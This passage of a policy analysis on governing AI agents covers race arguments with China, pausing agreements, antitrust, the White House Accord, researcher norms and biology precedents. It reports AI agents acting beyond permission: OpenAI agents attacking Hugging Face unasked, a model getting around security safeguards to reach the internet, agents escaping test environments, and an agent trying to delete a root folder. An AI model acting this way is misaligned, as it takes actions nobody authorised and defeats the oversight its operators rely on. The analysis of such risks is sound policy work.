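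Abiri counters the first by noting that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A lead that disappears that quickly is a poor reason to give up safety rules that could protect people for much longer. But someone who fears China could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, since a country with a small lead can lose it by slowing down even a little. The disagreement is about whether a short lead could be decisive. Being two months ahead would matter enormously if the first country to build a superintelligent system gained lasting power over the others.

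Abiri answers the second assumption by arguing that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Much of the supporting research concerns environmental regulation, as Abiri acknowledges, and one review of that research found generally small effects on competitiveness. The argument is a good defence of rules on reporting or testing, but a weaker one of requiring a person to approve every step, which could make a fast system take several times as long.

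But some rules on design would slow a country's research very little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If a rule instead slowed American progress by a fraction *s*, and the Chinese company continued at its usual speed, the lead would shrink by *s* months every month and last about 6/*s* months.

| Effect of the rule on American progress | Time until the rival catches up |
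|---|---|
| 5% slower | 10 years |
| 20% slower | 2½ years |
| 50% slower | 1 year |
| Complete pause | 6 months |

A rule requiring human approval for large payments might belong in the first row, because it would hardly affect how companies develop new models. A rule that also covered the agents companies use for their own research could belong in the second or third. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause than against a modest rule on products. The times in the table would be longer if the Chinese company depended on copying American advances, because it would then slow down too. They would be shorter if it made a breakthrough of its own.

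Abiri considers the third assumption, that winning without safeguards makes a country safer, the most dangerous. Without rules, a country's own AI systems could help its enemies spread disinformation in the near term and help small groups make biological weapons somewhat later. In the longer term, countries would race to deploy systems that none of them could control. The argument about control is the most persuasive, because a government gains nothing by being first to build an agent that escapes. But a country that regulates alone would still be exposed to an agent that escaped elsewhere.

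Each side also has to make assumptions about China. People who oppose restraint assume that China will go ahead whatever the United States does, so American caution wouldn't make China more cautious. They also have to believe that an advanced Chinese agent would be more dangerous than an American one built in a hurry. Trump's view that the United States is ahead "by a lot" is hard to reconcile with this position, because a country with a large lead can more easily give some of it up.

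Abiri's case for domestic rules assumes much less about China, since many of the benefits would come even if China did nothing. But it holds only if China's gains from any lead are small or short-lived. Supporters of a treaty have to assume the most. They must assume that China's leaders fear an uncontrolled agent more than coming second, and that inspectors would catch cheating early enough for the penalty to outweigh the gain. Chinese supporters of a treaty have to make the same assumptions about Washington.

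Public statements can't establish what either government would actually accept. Proposing to inspect one data centre in each country would be a better test. Even a refusal would reveal something about a government's intentions, and if both agreed, the inspections would give them their first practical experience of checking each other's chips.

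## Can companies hold one another to safer designs by agreement?

AI companies could also agree to restrict themselves without waiting for the US or Chinese government to act. They know their own systems better than legislators do, and a few executives can settle terms much faster than a legislature can pass a law. But each company will keep to the agreement only while it expects to do better that way than by cheating.

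### What keeps an agreement together

An agreement between competitors is most likely to hold when it has few members, each can see what the others are doing, any member that cheats or leaves stands to lose a lot, and no strong competitor stays outside.

In the earlier example of two rival companies, each earned 100 a year if both sold the safer design and 85 if both sold an unrestricted agent. A company that cheated while its rival complied earned 120. Without a regulator, the only punishment for cheating is that the rival starts selling unrestricted agents too. If the rival takes a year to notice, the cheating company gains 20 that year and then loses 15 a year, so it stays ahead for another 16 months. A company that expected the market to be settled within two years would cheat. If the rival notices after three months, the cheating company gains only 5 and loses that over the next four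 months.

The number of members matters because one departure can end the agreement. If each member has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that all of them stay is 86% with three members but only 36% with 20. A strong outsider can also end the agreement. If a third company's agent took more than 15% of the members' profits, the members would earn more by abandoning the agreement, assuming they could still earn 85 each by selling agents.

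Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an agreement among them would have a manageable number of members. Companies that don't join are a bigger problem, because Chinese developers are not far behind. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in June 2026, when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said that all the leading labs would need to take part and have a credible way to show that they were doing so.

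Companies in an agreement would find some promises much easier to check than others. If they promised that their AI agents would ask before spending money, any of them could check by buying a rival's product and trying it. It would be much harder to check a promise to slow down research, or a promise about the agents a company uses in its own laboratories.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett set out an early five-step design for such an agreement in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), written while they were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

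1. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer also pauses work on similar models and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
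5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

| Version | Who checks | What makes a company pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Whistleblowers and the public | Public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Penalties in a contract |
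| Mutual auditor | One auditor that all the developers hire | The terms of the audit contract |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines |

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising, because one organisation would apply the same tests to everyone and would have enough access to notice some breaches. Rivals would also not need to inspect each other. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but having one lab scrutinise another was among the least popular ideas.

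A contract is a weak way to enforce a pause, because a company can carry on and pay the penalty. If another month of training were worth $3 billion to it, a $1 billion penalty wouldn't stop it. Raising the penalty to $10 billion wouldn't solve this, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment far larger than a reasonable estimate of the harm. Alaga and Schuett also doubt that developers would sign a binding agreement at all. If they did, a company that had fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, or even try to trigger one.

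The scheme is a capability rule that also slows the pace for a while, so it does nothing in particular for safer designs.

### Competition law

Alaga and Schuett leave one serious obstacle, antitrust law, for lawyers to resolve. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", by asking whether the agreement does competition more harm than good, and they may not count a benefit to public safety.

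In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an ethics rule that stopped members of the National Society of Professional Engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that a group can't defend a restriction on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Companies would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement to sell only tools by saying that competition was pushing them all towards dangerous agents.

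Companies that agree to slow AI development risk being sued. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, reported on 19 September that American competition lawyers feared a collective slowdown could be illegal. Two days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers. Successful plaintiffs in such cases can recover three times what they lost. If a court found that ten million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for a year, the companies would owe $720 million.

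AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects antitrust experts' views on agreements to slow AI. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what companies may do. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they describe. Such a letter would reassure companies, but subscribers could still sue.

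One expert suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. In the 1980s, for instance, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code. A standard for AI agents could be abused in the same way, for example by requiring an expensive safeguard that only the largest companies owned.

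Some state legislators want the companies to reach an agreement anyway. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the labs to negotiate a framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. They think AI is advancing faster than governments can act, though they don't see the framework as a replacement for law. But their statement doesn't protect the companies from federal antitrust law, and a record of the negotiations could become evidence against the companies.

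Companies run much less legal risk if each acts alone and hopes that the others will follow. They can also ask for a law that binds them all, since a company that obeys it hasn't made an agreement with its rivals.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control and audit that the accord asks companies to set up.

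Suppose an agent breaks into another company's network during a test. The first layer of oversight is the internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, which should detect the break-in. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent outside auditor who assesses the controls again. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

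The fourth layer could be valuable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the staff who gave those warnings had reported to an independent committee, the executives would have found the warnings harder to ignore.

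The accord's defenders say it shows that the industry can take responsibility for itself. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord also came together much faster than a statute could have, and its measures could still become law later.

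Critics can point out that nothing happens to a company that ignores the accord. It creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was just "a start". The accord has two features that help an agreement last, few members and some outside checking, but it has no penalty for leaving, and no Chinese company signed it.

Nvidia's membership might have provided a way to penalize companies that broke the agreement, since most AI developers depend on its chips. Nvidia could in principle refuse to supply them. But it would lose sales by doing so, and if the members jointly cut off a rival, they would again face problems under competition law.

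The accord also doesn't cover design or pace. Gan expects it not to slow the race, and a company could set up all four layers while building agents with no fixed limits. The nearest thing to a restriction on agents is a provision that companies should ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which is a performance standard for one kind of harm. On the day its president signed the accord, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, which the accord allows.

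### What Anthropic did alone

Two weeks earlier, Amodei (2026) had called for stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. He accepted that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

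Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the company was following its own safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI said he agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Wheatley's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

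Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators can do much without government backing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. He also sees a problem with who pays the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the company staff beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if AI investors pay them well, they won't be independent. This is a good argument for public funding and a legal right of access. But even badly paid evaluators could notice that a company had broken a simple promise, such as running its agents only inside a sealed network.

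In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced further steps on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It had also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help make future models more capable.

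Amodei would like the law to go further, with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he would also block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. These rules would limit pace and capability, with tests to support them, but none would require a safer design.

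OpenAI responded the same day with an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

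### Six weeks, or two to three days

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial". He writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting training will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate, but even four days would be less than a tenth of the delay. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the model will presumably start training with better methods than it would have had in November.

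Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay can take away a large part of Anthropic's lead without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. A company acting alone would therefore give up a lot for little benefit, which is the reason for wanting an agreement or a law.

The 14-day wait looks more useful because it would apply again with each new frontier model and because it restricts the models that speed up research. If Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland's estimates rise to about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

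They also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international deal.

Amodei hopes that Anthropic can influence its rivals by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. Altman's promise on evaluators suggests that companies sometimes match each other without a contract. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence,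 and so encourages its rivals to race too.

Setting an example should work best for practices that impress recruits and lose few sales. Using outside evaluators probably meets both conditions, but a company that stopped selling unrestricted agents would lose customers to competitors.

### Do the leaders propose rules that protect them?

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want to slow down because they are ahead. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, sees a commercial motive, since an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic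 Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed to go public.

Suspicion of a pace rule is reasonable, because the rule can help the leading company. Suppose a company is three months ahead and a rule halves everyone's speed. Its nearest rival now needs six months to reach the leader's present level, which gives the leader twice as long to sell the better product. Compliance costs can also help the leader. A cost of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million.

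Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but says that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they hindered it. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for the sake of its mission. Some of his proposals count against Karpf's claim. The 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it delays a leader more than a follower. Amodei also opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with AI regulation, and he wants states to be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government. A company mainly seeking protection would probably ask for that exemption from liability and for federal limits on state laws.

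A rule can be good even when it serves a company's interests, since car makers can profit from a seat-belt law that also saves lives. But self-interest is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the thresholds and choose the auditors. The critics could also point out that neither the accord nor Amodei's proposals include a rule on design, which would restrict the agents that Anthropic and OpenAI most want to sell.

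### Could an agreement cover design?

An agreement to sell only tools would almost certainly fail. Customers want agents, so any company outside the agreement could take a lot of business from its members, and each member would gain a lot by leaving. The agreement would also be hard to defend in court, because the members would be agreeing not to sell a popular product.

A narrower agreement has a better chance. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and one standard could require agents to get a person's approval before they make a large payment, delete records or publish software. OpenAI's Dots already ask before sensitive actions, so at least one member seems willing to accept the delay. In the 60-step example, approving only the risky steps took just six minutes.

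A small cost also makes the agreement easier to enforce, because companies gain less by cheating. If cheating earned a company 2 a year instead of 20, and an auditor caught half the cheats, a penalty of 4 would be enough to deter it. Losing a safety certificate might cost that much if banks or insurers preferred certified agents. That preference would also push other companies to join. To reduce the legal risk, the standard would have to be open to every developer, not restrict prices, and cover no more than safety requires.

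Companies could set similar standards for bounded agents, such as a default spending limit or a maximum running time. But customers would want to raise these limits, and a company that made this easy would sell more. An agreement could also set how cautious a guardrail must be, so that no member could attract customers by loosening its own. Such an agreement for Scientist AI will have to wait until LawZero has a guardrail that companies can use.

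All of these standards would apply to products that an auditor can buy and test. The agents that companies use for their own research are harder to audit and may be the most dangerous. Embedded evaluators could check whether those agents stay within agreed limits, which may be the most useful thing Amodei's proposal could do for safer designs. Without a law, though, a company could ask the evaluators to leave as soon as the limits became too expensive.

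## Can norms among AI researchers and engineers hold back autonomous agents?

An AI company can less easily do without the researchers and engineers who build its agents than without evaluators, who can work there only while the company wants them. If most researchers and engineers thought it was unprofessional to build an unrestricted agent, a company might struggle to build one even if the law allowed it and its rivals were doing so.

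### How a norm works without a law

A professional norm is a rule that most people in an occupation follow, expect colleagues to follow, and think less of others for breaking. Its most direct effect is that people refuse to do work that would break it. In February 2006, two anaesthesiologists withdrew from the execution of Michael Morales in California hours before it was due to begin, because they thought their role would be unethical. A judge would let the execution go ahead only with a medical professional involved, and the state couldn't find another. California has not executed anyone since, although later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium also contributed.

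That refusal worked because only a small, licensed group could do the job, whereas nobody needs a licence to build an AI agent. Licences also let a profession enforce its norms on members who don't share them. A civil engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose the right to practise, so a builder can't easily hire a less careful engineer when one refuses.

Journals and funders can enforce a norm too, by refusing to publish or pay for work that breaks it. This is a serious threat to a university biologist, who needs both grants and publications. It matters much less to a leading AI company, because investors and customers pay for its research and it can sell an agent without publishing how it works.

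Professional societies can damage a member's standing. The Association for Computing Machinery, one of the main societies in computing, tells members in its code of ethics to report signs of risk and to consider blowing the whistle if their leaders don't act (ACM, 2018). ACM also says a member's own ethical judgment should be "the final guide" in deciding whether to accept an assignment. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the code requires frequent reassessment of those risks; otherwise the system "should not be deployed". A company that kept reassessing its agent could therefore sell it and still comply.

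Under the enforcement procedures that ACM had in 2022, a member who broke the code could receive a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or publications, or expulsion. If a case went to ACM's full council, three-quarters of the council had to agree on any penalty. Don Gotterbarn, who led the writing of the code, said that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under its previous code but that "it didn't happen a lot", according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). ACM can't impose these penalties on engineers who never joined, and a member it expels can keep the same job.

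The code of ethics of the engineering society IEEE commits members to put public safety first, to disclose dangers promptly and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. It contains no explicit limit on how autonomously an AI system may act. An engineer could cite the code to justify refusing to build an unrestricted agent, but a colleague who thought the agent was safe enough could also cite it to justify building one.

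### The case against fully autonomous agents

The clearest proposal for a limit comes from *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the AI platform Hugging Face. The paper sorts systems into five levels by how much the AI model controls. The examples in the table are new.

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
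| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises a customer's email |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends the email to refunds or to technical support |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Looks up order 4417 |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Checks the order, contacts the courier and issues a refund |
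| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes a program to get into a courier's system that its developers never connected |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and research on agents and considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They found both benefits and risks. For instance, more autonomous systems can be more helpful and efficient, but their errors can compound, and they can do more damage if someone hijacks them.

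Mitchell and colleagues object to the top level because a system that writes and runs its own code might find a way round its developers' restrictions, such as a block on contacting outsiders. At the other four levels, developers decide what code the system can use, so they can enforce such restrictions. The paper's authors see many foreseeable harms from the top level and "no clear benefit", so they recommend keeping some human control. They give the example of 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

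They also respond to the objection that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that if anyone builds such a system, people should keep some control over it. This is reasonable if the system would be nearly as useful under human control, but they don't estimate how much performance it would lose.

It is hard to decide which systems a norm against fully autonomous agents would cover, because definitions of full autonomy differ. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) includes a table of levels in which any model that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous. Elsewhere, the paper limits the term to systems that can do this "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that works in a sealed test environment meets the first definition but not the second. *AI Must not be Fully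 Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy but defines it as the ability to develop new objectives. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although programmers use agents every day that write and run code and so meet the table's definition.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels of increasing autonomy, in which the user is, in turn, an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that developers can choose the level separately from the system's ability. An agent that writes excellent code but asks before running each command would have little autonomy on this scale, yet it could count as fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' table. Engineers can't enforce a norm against autonomous agents on one another if they disagree about which agents break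 it.

A norm against the top level of autonomy would restrict design only slightly. Companies could still sell multi-step agents, which would continue to compete with tools and Scientist AI. Bounded AI would benefit most, because its developers already specify what it is allowed to do.

Voluntary restraint on agents has also been short-lived so far. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases autonomously, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. OpenAI's Dots now make purchases, though they ask before taking sensitive actions.

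### What biologists gave up

Biologists have held back from dangerous work several times, and people often suggest them as a model for AI. Three of these cases show what a norm needs to last.

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of work, and scientists widely complied.

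About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Low-risk work needed ordinary laboratory care, while riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. They kept some experiments off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years as evidence of safety built up.

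Researchers sacrificed little at Asilomar. They stopped some of their work for about seven months and then continued with extra equipment. The NIH could also enforce the rules through its funding. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the university's approval, and he later lost federal grants and a senior post. Private companies didn't have to follow the NIH rules, but most said they would.

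A stricter norm applies to heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on. An international summit in 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a baby until people had resolved the safety problems and broadly agreed that it was appropriate. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later.

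The norm against implanting edited embryos did not stop He Jiankui. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy, but none raised the alarm publicly. Afterwards, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019, Russia's health ministry said it was too early for such work.

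More than 70 countries now prohibit heritable editing, so the restraint no longer depends on scientists' disapproval alone. It also requires fairly little sacrifice, because most couples who might pass on a genetic disease can avoid doing so by having doctors test their embryos. Commercial interest may make the restraint harder to maintain. In 2025, the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to research embryo editing, although it said it would not try to create a baby until it could show that the technique was safe.

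Scientists called for restraint on mirror life before anyone had created it. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and someone might eventually build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that few natural predators could digest it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up that work.

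The scientists who opposed creating mirror bacteria thought one was at least a decade away, so no company had to withdraw a product. They also left researchers free to make individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as drugs.

| Restraint | What people gave up | What supports it | The position for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A few months of some research, then the cost of precautions | Conditions on public grants | Private money pays for most frontier research |
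| Heritable gene editing | One use of a technique, which most patients can do without | Criminal law, medical regulators and employers | No comparable law or licence exists |
| Mirror bacteria | A distant research goal | Funders and a small group of specialists | Millions of people already have agents |

Biologists also had limits that were easier to recognise than a limit on autonomous agents would be, because agents differ from tools only by degree. Doctors can test whether a child carries an edited gene, and chemists can tell a molecule from its mirror image.

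AI shares one advantage with these cases, since only a few organisations can train the most capable models and their senior researchers mostly know one another. That makes a meeting like Asilomar easier to organise, but the attendees would have to give up their employers' most valuable products.

Asilomar is the most useful precedent for a narrower norm, because it let research continue with precautions. Under a similar norm for AI, engineers might be free to build capable agents but expected to keep them in sealed environments until tests showed that the limits held. The biologists had mostly overestimated the danger, so they could relax their rules. AI researchers can't count on that, since agents have already escaped from test environments.

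### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The petition had more than 1,300 signatures by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026).

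The petition warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". This work would prepare for a possible rule on the pace of AI development, but the petition doesn't ask for safer designs or for any company to slow down now.

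The statement also says that companies don't slow down by themselves because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". Amodei and the other senior signatories have more power than almost anyone to slow a company down, so their signatures are strong evidence that they think restraint by one company would fail.

The petition can be read as an early stage of a norm. People often keep quiet about a worry until they learn that their colleagues share it, and employees of rival companies signed this petition about a worry they shared. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, saw its main value as building shared awareness that coordination is needed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. But he would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms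 themselves before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned response would be better than a panicked one.

The signatories were also a small minority of lab employees. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (as thezvi), reproduces a count by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google's AI divisions, or roughly 4% overall. The share among researchers was probably higher, because the staff numbers include people in jobs such as sales.

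Signing seems to have carried little risk for employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies endorsed the petition. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the petition's mild language, arguing that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately.

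The petition shows that many people share a concern, but not that they have a norm against building dangerous systems. Signers did not promise to refuse any work, and the petition does not specify any conduct that colleagues should condemn. Its main argument even gives engineers a reason to keep building these systems, because if a slowdown by one company achieves nothing, one engineer's refusal presumably achieves even less.

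A conditional pledge would be closer to a norm. Researchers could promise to stop work on a particular kind of agent once, say, 60% of the research staff at each leading company had promised the same. They wouldn't have to act alone, and the participating companies wouldn't fall behind one another. But companies outside the pledge could still overtake them, and the researchers would first have to agree on which agents the pledge covered.

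### Employees who doubt their own models

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The article appeared on 9 September, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Concern seems to have grown by November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees also feared that executives would put profit before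 safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Staff opinion may have contributed to these positions, but the report doesn't show that it did. The models' behaviour and government pressure are other plausible reasons.

The sources spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't easily check what they said or judge how many of their colleagues agree. Their anonymity also suggests that criticising an employer's decisions is riskier than signing a petition the employer supports.

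A norm against releasing these models would leave a large gap, because agents could go on doing AI research inside the companies. Keeping future models internal is one option that staff are debating. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A norm that covered only products might even push the most capable agents further from public view.

### What researchers and developers say about limits

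Two interview studies suggest which limits people in AI might accept. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But they disagreed about whether to set "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response if anyone crosses them. Almost all favoured more transparency.

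Some researchers' objections to red lines apply equally to a professional norm. One said that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the danger people care about. For example, a limit on a test score is easy to check, but a system might exceed it without being dangerous or be dangerous without reaching it. Another researcher expected verifying compliance to be "a nightmare".

Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI would improve itself explosively, so the two groups might not support the same restriction. The sample is also unlikely to be typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject.

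For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 agent developers at IBM. The developers worried most about failures that would damage the product, such as errors that build up over many steps. One said that an agent could break its rules, so "the constraints are not really constraints". Another's agent had tried to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its files.

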